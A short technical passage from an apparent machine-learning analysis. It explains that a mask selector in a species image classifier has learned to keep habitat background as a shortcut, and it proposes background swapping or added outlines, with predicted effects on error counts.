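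The selector has most likely learned to keep habitat because habitat predicts the species in training. A larger predictor could fix at most the 65 errors that remain with true outlines, so it makes more sense to change what the selector learns from, for example by swapping the backgrounds of its training images or providing outlines for a few hundred of them. If that works, the count with the learned mask should move towards 905, and the share of wrong answers that match the habitat should fall towards one in nine. If the count moves but the share doesn't fall, some of the remaining errors still come from the habitat.
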